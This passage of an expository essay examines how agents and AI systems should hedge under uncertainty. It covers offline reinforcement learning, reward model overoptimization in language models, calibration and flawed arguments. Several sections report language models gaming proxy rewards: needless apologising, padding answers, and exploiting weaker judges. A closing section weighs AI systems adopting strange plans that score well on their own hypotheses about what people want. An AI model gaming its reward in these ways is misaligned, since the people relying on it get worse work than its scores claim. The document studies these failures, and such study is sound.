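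Choosing between the two actions at random earns half as much on average as always switching. When *c* is greater than 1/*ε* − 1, both policies lose on average, and the random one loses half as much. For example, with *ε* = 0.01 and *c* = 199, always switching loses 1 per step and acting at random loses 0.5.

The proof does not support randomising, because always staying loses nothing. It does count against acting on the most likely world, which fails here for the same reason that following the more probable moral theory failed in the three-option case. An agent that maximises its average return would stay.

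Another of their constructions shows how memory changes the right amount of caution. The agent is equally likely to be in world A or world B. One action gives a reward of 1 in world A and −2 in world B, a second gives the reverse, and staying gives 0. An agent without memory should always stay, although staying is not the best action in either world. But an agent that can remember, and has at least two steps, should try one of the risky actions. It loses 0.5 on average at the first step, learns which world it is in, and then gets 1 at every later step.

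When an agent needs randomness, it needs it only at certain points. Suppose a path forks ten times and the goal is either at the far left or at the far right. An agent that can't remember earlier attempts does best to toss a coin at the first fork and then keep turning the same way, which succeeds in half its attempts. If it tosses a coin at every fork, it succeeds in one attempt in 1,024. Adding the same amount of randomness to every action is therefore a poor way to allow for doubt.

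### A test without the penalty

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, compared the Bayesian approach with pessimism. They began with a two-armed bandit problem and a dataset containing only one arm, which gave a reward half the time. The models they trained on this dataset made similar predictions for that arm, but their predictions varied about ten times as much for the other.

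With a large enough penalty, the agent chose the familiar arm in all 100 rounds, no matter how often the unseen arm would have won. Without the penalty, the agent learned to try the unseen arm briefly and then settle on the better one. It did slightly worse than the penalized agent when the unseen arm was worse, and much better when the unseen arm was better. If every win rate for the unseen arm is equally likely, the penalized agent wins half of its rounds on average, while an agent that always knew the better arm would win 62.5%, so exploring could add at most 12.5 percentage points.

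Long control tasks are harder, because removing the penalty brings back the inflated values. NEUBAY, the method Ni and colleagues developed, deals with this by simulating much longer runs. It trains 100 models of the world and uses one at a time to simulate the results of the agent's actions. After *H* steps, it adds up the simulated rewards and uses *Q* only to estimate the value of later rewards. Any error in that estimate is multiplied by *γ*^*H*. If *γ* is 0.99, 95% of the error remains after 5 steps, 53% after 64 and less than 1% after 512.

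Errors in the models also build up over a long run, so NEUBAY stops a simulation when the models' predictions differ more than they ever do on the recorded data. In most tasks, its longer simulations ran for 64 to 512 steps, while earlier methods usually stopped after 1 to 20. When Ni and colleagues shortened the runs with a stricter stopping rule, the agent badly overestimated the value of its actions and scored close to zero on many datasets.

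The table compares NEUBAY with other methods on 33 datasets from simulated control tasks. It gives average scores on a scale where random behaviour scores about 0 and an expert about 100. For object handling and mazes, it includes only other methods that also learn a model of the world.

| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and hopping (D4RL) | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
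| Running and hopping (NeoRL) | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Object handling | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY had the best average score yet on 7 of the 33 datasets, and 3 of those improvements were statistically significant. However, a pessimistic method had a higher average in each group of tasks. The results show that an agent can do well offline without a penalty, but they do not show that it generally does better that way.

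NEUBAY's results depended heavily on the kind of behaviour recorded in the dataset. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets with mostly poor behaviour and 5 of 7 with fairly good and varied behaviour, but on only 3 of 15 with fairly good but narrow behaviour. These results fit the guarantee for pessimism, since staying close to the dataset works well when it contains a good policy. They also fit the two-arm test, where exploring helped because the dataset left out something better.

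Ni and colleagues then put a penalty back into NEUBAY and changed nothing else. The averages for object handling and mazes leave out tasks where the agent scored about zero.

| Tasks | No penalty | *λ* = 0.2 | *λ* = 1 | *λ* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running and hopping (D4RL) | 80.1 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| Running and hopping (NeoRL) | 64.7 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Object handling | 42.2 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
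| Four-legged robot in a maze | 43.2 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

A strong penalty lowered the average score in every group, but the effect of a penalty varied widely between datasets. On one narrow dataset from a hopping robot, the right penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. In the mazes, any penalty ruined performance, although rival methods with other forms of pessimism did much better there than NEUBAY. No single value of *λ* suited every dataset, and the designer could not tell from the data which value to use.

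Memory helped in the mazes but not on the NeoRL tasks. In the mazes, an agent that could see only the current situation scored 1.3, while the agent with memory scored 43.2. On the NeoRL tasks, the agent without memory scored slightly higher, 66.8 against 64.7. Adapting during use therefore can't explain all of NEUBAY's success.

The NEUBAY experiment removes one way of acting on doubt but relies more heavily on another. NEUBAY uses the disagreement between its models to decide when to stop a simulation, so doubt still limits what the agent can learn from simulated experience.

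Ni and colleagues also prove that a Bayesian agent can outperform one that prepares for the worst plausible world. Their proof uses a favourable example, in which the agent's posterior includes the true world, so it does not establish how common this advantage is.

### When the agent will keep learning

The case against pessimism is stronger if the agent will go on learning after its release. In the position paper *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that offline training should then produce a good starting point for learning instead of a finished policy. Such an agent needs to remember what has happened, keep trying uncertain actions that might be valuable, and correct itself when they fail.

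Too much pessimism can make a good action almost impossible to rediscover. If training leaves an action with a probability of one in a million, the agent has only about a 1% chance of trying it in 10,000 choices, whereas at one in a thousand it is almost certain to try it. The paper cites recent evidence that further reinforcement learning of large AI models often makes existing behaviours more or less common without reliably adding new ones. Further training may therefore fail to recover an action that offline training has nearly eliminated.

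This is a good reason not to rule out actions just because nobody has recorded them. It applies only if the agent can tolerate a bad result from trying them, and the paper acknowledges that an adaptive agent may still need to be risk-averse.

### What a simulated robot cannot lose

A failed experiment does much less harm in these benchmarks than in many of the places where people want to use offline learning. A simulated robot that falls over loses at most the rest of that run, then starts again undamaged.

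Suppose an agent has 100 rounds and a familiar action that gives a reward of 0.5 each time. It thinks there is a 50% chance that an untried action gives a reward of 1 each time, and a 50% chance that it fails.

| What a failure does | Expected total if the agent tries the new action first |
|---|---|
| Pays nothing for one round | 74.75 |
| Ends the run | 50 |
| Ends the run and does damage worth 30 | 35 |

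The familiar action is worth 50 in total, so the agent should explore in the first case and refuse in the third, even though it gives the new action the same chance of failing in both. A Bayesian agent can work this out for itself only if its models include the damage, and the benchmarks hardly test whether the models would. Ni and colleagues even gave their agent the rule for when a run ends, so it didn't have to learn which situations counted as a fall. They suggest bringing back the penalty where safety is critical.

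The benchmarks were also easier than real use because Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by trying out agents in the true environment, and reported the best results. This is common practice, and the rival methods benefited too, but a hospital with only its old files could not do the same. Choosing the settings without such trials is hard because, as Jiang and Xie point out, many standard methods can't identify the right one of two candidate value functions from recorded data alone. The scores therefore show how well each form of caution can work once someone has found the right amount, which an agent unsure of itself doesn't know.

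Finally, the benchmarks scored each agent by the same kind of reward that its record contained, so the agents could be wrong about how the world works but not about what counted as success.

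## Evidence from agents trained on rewards that may be wrong

Developers train language models partly on a score that only approximates what people want. To produce the score, they ask people which of two responses they prefer and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the answers. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. A simpler method, best-of-*n* sampling, leaves the language model unchanged, draws *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Both methods can also favor responses that the reward model overrates. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore tells developers to check the finished system against fresh human judgments rather than rely on a high score.

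### When the score rises and quality falls

Human judgments are too expensive for a large study of this problem. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large reward model stand in for people. Its "gold" scores counted as true quality, and it labelled the comparisons on which they trained smaller "proxy" reward models. As they optimised harder against a proxy, the gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-*n* sampling, it followed the curve

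*d*(*a* − *bd*),

where *a* and *b* are constants and *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities of different responses have moved from the original model's. The gold score peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*). They chose this formula from data with *n* up to 1,000, and it held up when they tried 60,000.

Ordinary noise cannot explain the fall. If true quality and the proxy's error are independent and normally distributed, Smith and Winkler's correction for the optimiser's curse applies. Each extra point of proxy score then adds, on average, a fixed fraction of a point of true quality, so harder optimisation improves true quality by less than the proxy score suggests but does not reduce it. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors in their experiment must have been of another kind.

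*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Reinforcement learning then pushed the language model to apologise persistently, and the training collapsed. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that overrates every response by the same amount would not cause this damage, because it would still rank them correctly. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the responses that optimisation finds.

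The same pattern appears when an AI judge scores responses against a written list of criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on medical questions using a weaker judge's scores and checked the results with a stronger judge. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak.

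To counter this, they left out a random selection of the criteria at each step, so that no trick worked every time. With about half of the criteria missing, the average score late in training rose from 50.4% to 57.4% on science and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine. The best scores during training barely changed, so the method mostly helped by reducing the later decline. It randomises the test, not the model's answers, which makes the test harder to exploit, much as Ann's coin toss in matching pennies kept Bob from exploiting a fixed choice.

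### Staying close to the original model

Developers usually hedge against a faulty reward model by penalising the language model for moving away from its original version. Training then maximises the average reward minus *β* times the KL divergence from the original model, the same kind of trade-off as in Goldilocks' Law. If *π*₀(*y*) is the original probability of response *y* and *r*(*y*) is its reward, the best new probability is proportional to

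*π*₀(*y*) × *e*^(*r*(*y*)/*β*).

Suppose the original model apologises needlessly in 1% of its responses, and the reward model rates those responses 2 points too high but rates the rest, which are all equally good, correctly. Training raises the share of needless apologies to 7% with *β* = 1, 36% with *β* = 0.5, and over 99% with *β* = 0.2. The formula does not include the developer's credence that the reward model is wrong. The protection depends on the size of the error, how rare the bad response was to begin with, and *β*.

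In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty worked like stopping training early. At any given distance from the original model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings. A model can also get worse while staying close to the original. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's accuracy fell from 50% to 33% between training steps 15 and 45, while its proxy reward rose and its KL divergence from the original model stayed below 0.01. These accuracy figures come from only 84 test questions, but on a larger set the fully trained model's accuracy had fallen by 43 percentage points.

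How far a model should move depends on how much evidence supports the reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse a simple model in which the true rewards of responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. With *M* human comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, the possible gain in true reward is roughly

*σ*√(2 × min{*K*, log(*pM*)}),

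where *p* is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The developer should therefore let *K* grow in step with log(*pM*). A smaller *K* wastes evidence, and a larger one risks optimising the proxy's errors. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.7 more KL divergence. In experiments with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gold score closely followed the predicted square root of log *M*.

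*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that reasoning models trained more conservatively on fixed data can exploit their reward more when they later learn from new attempts.

### Doubt can raise a score or lower it

A reward model normally gives each response a single number. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace it with a probability distribution and ask what number the training should then use. They derive two answers:

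optimistic score = *β* log E[*e*^(*r*/*β*)]

pessimistic score = −*β* log E[*e*^(−*r*/*β*)]

Here E means the average over the possible rewards. The optimistic score comes from treating *e*^(*r*/*β*) as the probability that a response succeeds and averaging it. The exponential curve gets steeper as the reward rises, so a chance of a very high reward counts for more than an equal chance of a very low one. The pessimistic score comes from an imagined opponent, like the one in Hansen and Sargent's robust control, who can make the reward distribution worse but is penalized for doing so.

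If the uncertainty follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the scores are *μ* + *σ*²/(2*β*) and *μ* − *σ*²/(2*β*). Suppose a familiar response has a mean reward of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, while an unusual one has a mean of 1.3 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the original model is equally likely to give either response and that *β* = 1.

| Score used in training | Familiar response | Unusual response | Chance of the unusual response |
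|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.30 | 57% |
| Optimistic | 1.02 | 1.80 | 69% |
| Pessimistic | 0.98 | 0.80 | 46% |

The same doubt makes the unusual response more likely under an optimistic score and less likely under a pessimistic one. An agent that maximises the average penalised reward would use the mean and ignore the spread. Some pessimism can still be justified as a rough correction for the optimiser's curse, if the means haven't already been corrected for it. The optimistic score requires the extra assumption that success depends exponentially on reward, which is strange to assume about a reward model suspected of being wrong.

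Developers often estimate the uncertainty by training several reward models and measuring how much they disagree. They can then use the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Hahami and colleagues show that their pessimistic formula approaches the average as *β* becomes very large and the lowest score as *β* approaches zero. They also show that the average minus a penalty matches the formula exactly when the scores follow a bell curve. For other distributions, the penalty version can be badly wrong. Suppose eight reward models give a response a score of 1, two give it 0, and *β* = 0.1. The exact pessimistic score is 0.16, but the penalty version gives −0.09, which is lower than any of the ten models' scores.

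In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), both cautious rules prevented the decline in best-of-*n* sampling. They only reduced it in reinforcement learning, where eliminating it also required a small KL penalty. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that groups of reward models did better than single ones but still left some faults for the language model to exploit, because all the members made similar errors. If ten reward models all overrate apologies equally, the error doesn't make their scores differ, so a penalty on disagreement doesn't correct it.

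*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) comes closer to proportional hedging. Its method reduces a reward's influence in proportion to the disagreement among models and among human raters. But disagreement is not the same as the probability of error, as the apology example shows.

### Credit for the best of several answers

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, a Google DeepMind study by GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), uses doubt about the reward to produce varied behaviour. In its method, ROSA ("Randomized Objectives, Set Actions"), the agent starts with several possible reward functions and a probability for each. It draws *n* actions independently from its policy, finds the best score among them under each reward function, and averages those scores, weighted by the reward functions' probabilities. Training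 raises this average. An action earns credit under a reward function only if it scores higher than all the others, and the credit equals its margin over the second-best action.

To see what policy this favours, suppose that each reward function gives 1 to a single answer of its own and 0 to everything else. Let *αᵢ* be the probability of reward function *i*, and *pᵢ* the probability that the policy gives the matching answer. At least one of *n* draws matches with probability 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)*ⁿ*, so the quantity to maximise is

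Σᵢ *αᵢ*[1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)*ⁿ*].

Raising *pᵢ* slightly increases this at a rate of *nαᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)^(*n* − 1). As with the cookie jars, the rate must be the same for every answer in use at the best policy. When *n* is at least 2, this leads to the paper's Proposition 4.2. Number the reward functions from most to least probable. The best policy uses only the first *k* answers, with probabilities

*pᵢ* = 1 − (*k* − 1)*αᵢ*^(−1/(*n* − 1)) / Σⱼ *αⱼ*^(−1/(*n* − 1)),

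where the sum runs from 1 to *k*, and *k* is the largest number for which *pₖ* is positive.

Suppose an assistant has 0.8 credence that a user wants a brief answer and 0.2 that they want a detailed one. With *n* = 2, the formula gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, matching the credences. With *n* = 3, it gives 0.67 and 0.33, and as *n* grows, both probabilities approach one half. For two reward functions, the formula's probabilities are the best shares under the earlier family of power payoffs, with *g* = *n* − 1.

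The match at *n* = 2 disappears when there are three possibilities. The table shows the best policy for credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Actions drawn | Credence 0.5 | Credence 0.3 | Credence 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61% | 35% | 3% |
| 3 | 48% | 33% | 18% |
| 4 | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| 10 | 37% | 33% | 30% |

With two draws, the least likely possibility gets almost no probability, and if the credences were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it would get none. Three draws come close to matching the credences here, but no number of draws matches three credences exactly when they all differ. If every reward function is equally likely, the best policy gives all answers equal probability for any *n* of 2 or more.

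### How ROSA did in training

GX-Chen and colleagues first tried ROSA on a small language model that wrote only whole numbers. One reward function gave +1 if all the numbers in a response had the same parity (odd or even) as the last number in the prompt, −1 if they all had the opposite parity, and 0 for a mixture. The other reversed the signs. Averaging the two gives every response a reward of 0, so the model learned nothing from ordinary training or from a method that multiplied the reward by a bonus for variety. With ROSA, the model learned to give both kinds of single-parity response, and a single response satisfied a given preference about half the time.

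In another experiment, the researchers trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, on mathematics problems with four reward functions. Each required a correct answer within a different range of lengths, from under 400 characters to between 4,000 and 40,000. Ordinary training produced answers mostly in the 400 to 1,600 range. ROSA produced answers in all four ranges and was just as accurate overall. The paper prints two of ROSA's answers to the same question, one of 196 characters and one of 4,245. The researchers wanted long answers because these can teach more, but the longer answer repeats a two-step calculation several times and adds remarks about the uses of complex numbers. Even a reward designed to capture different preferences was a proxy that the model could satisfy with padding.

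In the most relevant experiment, each mathematics problem had eight judges, each of which gave a reward of 1 to any response that matched its target answer. In different runs, 6, 3 or 1 of the eight targets were correct, and the model wasn't told which. ROSA coped better with the faulty judges than ordinary training or two pessimistic rules, one of which used the lowest of the eight rewards and the other their average minus their standard deviation. Without further training, the ROSA models also had a better chance of getting at least one answer right in a given number of attempts at problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition.

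The panel was an especially hard test for pessimism. If one judge has a wrong target, no response can match all eight targets, so the rule that takes the lowest reward always gives 0 and the model has nothing to learn from. The other pessimistic rule gives a correct answer 0.75 − 0.43 = 0.32 when six judges are right. When three are right, it gives 0.375 − 0.48 = −0.11, which is less than the 0 it gives an answer that matches no target. These rules suit reward models that mostly agree and occasionally overrate something, and the experiment provides little evidence about how well they work in that case.

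### When only one answer counts

ROSA's mixed policies are best because the agent gets credit for the best of several attempts. With only one attempt (*n* = 1), ROSA's objective is ordinary expected reward, and the assistant should always give the answer it thinks the user is more likely to want. The table gives the chance of satisfying the user in the 0.8 and 0.2 case.

| How the assistant chooses | One answer | Best of two answers |
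|---|---|---|
| Always brief | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| At random, with odds of 80:20 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| One of each | Not possible | 1.00 |

Matching the credences loses 12 percentage points when the user sees one answer and gains 4 when the user sees two. GX-Chen and colleagues' claim that their method produces variety without sacrificing expected reward holds when the possible answers are equally good on average, as in their case of equally likely reward functions, but not here. In *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026) study the same objective as a way to explore, and state that an agent with no chance to retry should take the action it currently thinks best.

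Even with two answers, the random policy does worse than giving one of each. The random policy is best only for an agent that draws its answers independently, just as the square-root rule was best only for a searcher who couldn't remember where it had looked. The gain also depends on someone being able to recognise the better answer, which is easy for a user who knows what length they want but not possible for a panel of judges that includes several faulty ones.

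Training a model for the best of several attempts can lower its accuracy on a single attempt, even when the reward is certain. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) traces this to how such training weights problems. If the model has *k* attempts and solves a problem with probability *p* on each, the problem's weight is *k*(1 − *p*)^(*k* − 1). With eight attempts, a problem it solves 10% of the time has a weight of about 3.8, while one it solves 90% of the time has a weight of less than a millionth. If learning to solve the hard problems interferes with the skills needed for the easy ones, the model becomes less reliable on its first attempt.

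ROSA therefore supports variety when a user can choose among drafts, or when a model still needs a range of behaviors because it will be trained further. It gives an agent making a single irreversible choice no reason to match its choice probabilities to its credences.

### Learning to ask for help

An agent that can act only once may still hedge by choosing a safer action. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an agent can discover such actions without a designer labelling them as safe. The agent saw pictures of handwritten digits and chose among eleven actions. Naming the right digit earned a reward of 1, naming a wrong one earned 0, and the eleventh action, which the researchers thought of as asking for help, always earned 0.25. After training, the agent saw pictures of clothing and letters, with no further feedback.

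The agent trained a group of neural networks to predict the rewards. Their predictions were similar for digits but often differed for unfamiliar pictures. To choose a policy, the agent repeatedly drew *N* of the networks, found the *k* that predicted the worst results for its current policy, and improved the policy against their average. With *k* = *N*, it averages over all the networks drawn, while with *k* = 1 and *N* = 20 it comes close to preparing for the worst case. For example, if 8 of 20 networks classify a shoe as a 1, the average predicted reward for naming that digit is 0.4, and an averaging agent guesses. An agent that considers only the worst network expects a reward of 0 and asks for help.

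When shown pieces of clothing one at a time, the 1-of-20 agent asked for help 89% of the time, while agents that relied on a single network asked less than 2% of the time. The 1-of-20 agent asked for help with 68% of single letters, and the letters it didn't ask about looked like digits, such as *o* and *s*. It asked for help with less than 2% of familiar digits, and even the most cautious agents named about 97% of digits correctly.

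With the same 1-of-20 setting, the agent was much less cautious when it had to choose one policy for a whole collection of new pictures. It asked for help with 29% of the clothing pictures and only 3% to 6% of the letters. A network that is wrong about one shoe may be right about many others, so the worst network for the whole collection does less damage than the worst network for a single picture. The agent's hedging therefore depended on how the researchers grouped the choices as well as on its doubts.

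In another version, asking for help was worthwhile only when a signal showed that help was available. The cautious agents asked for help when it was available and otherwise chose digits for which a mistake carried a smaller penalty. Mohammedalamen and colleagues also built a simple driving game in which obstacles had appeared only beside the road during training. When obstacles appeared on the road, the cautious agents drove more slowly and hit fewer of them, while agents without this caution almost always drove at full speed. All of these tasks were small, and the designers chose *k* and *N*. The agents knew exactly how their actions would change the situation and were uncertain only about rewards.

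The agent also needed enough training data to become cautious. When the researchers added noise to the rewards and used only 1% of the digit pictures, preparing for worse cases no longer made the agent ask for help more often. The networks had too few examples to learn that asking for help reliably gave a small reward, so the agent was as unsure about the safe action as about the risky ones. With 10% of the pictures, preparing for worse cases again made the agent ask for help more often.

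## Whether an agent can measure its own unreliability

To hedge in proportion to its doubts, an agent must estimate how likely it is to be wrong, and for that it needs evidence about how often its judgments turn out to be true. Disagreement among its models can't provide the estimate, because the models may share a mistake. The agent's own credences can't provide it either. Suppose an agent is 99% sure of a claim and knows that it is. If its credences are consistent, it must give a 1% chance to being mistaken, because that is the chance that the claim is false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on epistemic self-doubt, the agent cannot consistently add that there is a 5% chance that it is confidently wrong. It therefore can't use its credences alone to find out whether 99% is too high.

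### Evidence about the thinker

*Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen 2010) describes two friends, equally reliable in the past, who split a restaurant bill and work out their shares in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45, and Christensen thinks the first should now be about equally confident in the two answers.

In another of his cases, a volunteer solves a simple logic puzzle and then learns that his coffee contained a drug. The drug makes 80% of people get such puzzles wrong almost every time, without noticing anything unusual. If the volunteer can't tell whether he is one of them, his credence in his answer should fall to roughly 20%. A friend who knows the same facts but drank no coffee has no reason to change her mind, whereas ordinary evidence about the puzzle would bear on her answer as much as on his.

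The philosopher Roger White discusses a simple rule under which an agent's confidence in its conclusion should equal the success rate it would have expected before it considered the question. Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz object that this ignores how well the agent reasoned. In their example, Anton and Ana draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and only Anton reasons correctly. Both then learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time. Under the simple rule, each should be 60% confident in their own conclusion, so Anton's better reasoning makes no difference. Sliwa and Horowitz think both should be 60% confident in the conclusion that the evidence supports. But Ana can't follow that advice, because she has misjudged which conclusion that is.

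*Second guessing* (Roush 2009) develops a rule that Ana could follow. It uses a calibration curve, which gives the agent's success rate at each level of confidence. If claims the agent believes with credence *x* are true a fraction *y* of the time, the agent should replace *x* with *y*. Suppose a witness is 95% sure that she recognises a murderer in a police line-up. If research shows that witnesses this confident are right 70% of the time, her credence should be 70%. If she thinks it equally likely that her own success rate is 70% or 95%, her credence should be 82.5%. Her original judgment still counts, because it determines which point on the curve applies. The rule can also raise the confidence of an underconfident agent.

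Roush's approach departs from a standard picture of rational belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt*, the statistician A. P. Dawid showed in 1982 that a forecaster who revises her probabilities because of a finite record of poor calibration is inconsistent, however bad the record. Roush avoids this inconsistency by treating the forecaster's success rate as an objective fact that the forecaster can be unsure of.

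Roush's correction uses a curve that has to come from a record of the agent's past judgments, and nobody can collect enough cases in a lifetime to be certain of their own curve. For moral theories there is no such record, because no one can check which theories are true. The correction is therefore least available for doubt about moral theories, which is the kind that proportional sharing is meant to handle.

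Some philosophers reject such corrections altogether. Aisha, the pilot from the first section, has instrument readings that support the conclusion that she has enough fuel, whatever her altitude. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and others argue that she should therefore stay confident about the fuel while also believing that her reasoning may be impaired. Horowitz replies that Aisha could then make many such calculations, count each as a success because she is confident in the answer, and absurdly conclude that the altitude has never affected her. A record shows that an agent is reliable only if something other than the agent's own confidence determines which of its judgments were right.

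Miriam Schoenfield offers a way to accept part of both views. Suppose someone needs to leave home at 10:30 but always runs half an hour late. Leaving at 10:30 is the best plan for her to carry out, but leaving at 10:00 is the best plan for her to make. Similarly, trusting the instruments is the best plan for Aisha to carry out perfectly, but lowering her confidence is the best plan for her to make, given that she may be impaired. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on higher-order evidence reports Horowitz's objection that the best plan to make may differ from person to person, so the distinction can't support one general rule. The objection seems right for hedging, since an agent that is usually too cautious needs a different correction from one that is usually too bold.

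### What overconfidence costs

An overconfident agent hedges too little. In Jackson's example, a physician named Jill can prescribe drug A, which has a value of about 90, or choose between drugs B and C. One of these would cure the patient, with a value of 100, and the other would kill the patient, with a value of −100. Suppose Jill studies some test results after a sleepless night and becomes 97% sure that B is the cure. She estimates the value of prescribing B as 0.97 × 100 − 0.03 × 100 = 94, so she chooses it over A.

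But suppose that when Jill is this tired, the diagnoses she is 97% sure of are right only 80% of the time. B then has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60, so she gives up 30 points by prescribing it instead of A. If she made the opposite error, and was only 80% sure of diagnoses that were right 97% of the time, she would prescribe A and give up only 4 points.

Proportional sharing would not protect her from the same bias. If she were dividing a research budget between two diagnoses, she would give the less likely one 3% of the money when its real chance of being right was 20%.

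### When the argument itself may be flawed

People who assess rare disasters can't build a calibration curve from past disasters, but they can allow for errors in their arguments. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's estimate is really the probability of a disaster if the expert's argument is sound. The full probability is

*P*(disaster) = *P*(disaster if sound) × *P*(sound) + *P*(disaster if flawed) × *P*(flawed).

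Suppose we estimate a risk at one in a billion, using an argument that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If the argument is flawed, the risk is one in ten thousand. Multiplying those two probabilities shows that the possible flaw adds one in ten million to the risk. The total is then roughly a hundred times the original estimate, and about 99% of it comes from the possible flaw.

The chance that the argument is flawed is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of retractions from medical journals, which suggests that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of the cases researchers have checked, even though a mistake can kill.

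Ord and colleagues estimate the chance of a flaw more carefully by considering separately whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built on it is adequate and whether the calculations are correct. An argument needs all three. If each has a 99.9% chance of being right, given that the earlier steps are, the argument has about a 0.3% chance of being flawed. Simple errors can survive extensive checking. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another required metric ones, and a widely used Java search program contained a bug for nine years.

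Allowing for a possible flaw in the reasoning matters most when the original estimate is extremely small. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the reasoning behind this estimate is flawed, and that if it is, the risk of disaster is one in a billion. The total risk is then about 10⁻¹⁸, and it would be about the same if Mangano had said 10⁻³⁰.

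Ord and colleagues agree that, for ordinary estimates, an unsound argument can be as likely to overstate a risk as to understate it. But if the estimate is one in a billion, the true probability can be only slightly lower, while it could be much higher. For the same reason, estimates very close to certainty should be lowered.

Another objection is that no argument is certain, so the extra risk can never be removed. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument can make it much smaller. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the risk is one in ten thousand when both are flawed, the possible flaws add one in ten billion, which is less than the original one in a billion. In practice, arguments about the same risk often use the same theory or data, so a second argument usually reduces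 the extra risk by less than this.

The least certain figure in the calculation is the risk if the argument is flawed. Changing it from one in ten thousand to one in a thousand, the figure Ord and colleagues use in their example, raises the total to about one in a million. No record of past cases shows which figure is right. The formula is useful for showing that an estimate is far too small, but it can't give a precise replacement.

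### A truth that is missing from the list

An agent can be well calibrated about every possibility it has considered and still have missed the true one. AI researchers disagree about how dangerous this is when a system is unsure what people want. Optimists argue that a system with many hypotheses about people's wishes will prefer plans that do well on all of them, and will ask for guidance when a plan would be very bad according to one of them. Sceptics answer that a powerful search may find strange plans whose extreme scores on a few hypotheses outweigh their scores on the rest.

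Suppose a system has three hypotheses and two plans:

| Plan | Hypothesis 1 (0.5) | Hypothesis 2 (0.3) | Hypothesis 3 (0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Strange | 30 | 10 | 0 | 18 |

If the system could ask a person which hypothesis is true, it would switch to the familiar plan if the answer was the third. Asking would raise the average by 2 points, from 18 to 0.5 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 20. If asking carries a penalty of more than 2 points, or if no available evidence can distinguish between the hypotheses, the system adopts the strange plan.

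The system could instead multiply the scores together, as in the weighted Nash formula. The strange plan then scores zero overall, because it is worthless on the third hypothesis, and the familiar plan wins. This protects every hypothesis on the list, but if the truth is an unlisted fourth hypothesis on which the strange plan scores −1,000, neither method takes that into account.

A partial remedy is to reserve some credence for "none of the above". Suppose the system gives 1% credence to an unknown hypothesis on which the strange plan scores −1,000 and the familiar one still scores 10. The strange plan's average is then 0.99 × 18 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 7.8, so the system chooses the familiar one. This remedy has the same weakness as the similar correction for a flawed argument, because the 1% and the −1,000 are guesses. The system also needs some way to recognise which plans are strange.

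Optimists suggest that a capable system could look for a hypothesis it has missed. Before adopting an unusual plan, it would try to come up with an account of people's wishes that fits everything it has observed and under which the plan would be disastrous. This could expose some oversights. But an inventive system could find such an account for almost any new plan, so it would still have to decide how likely each one is.

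### Credences without a precise value

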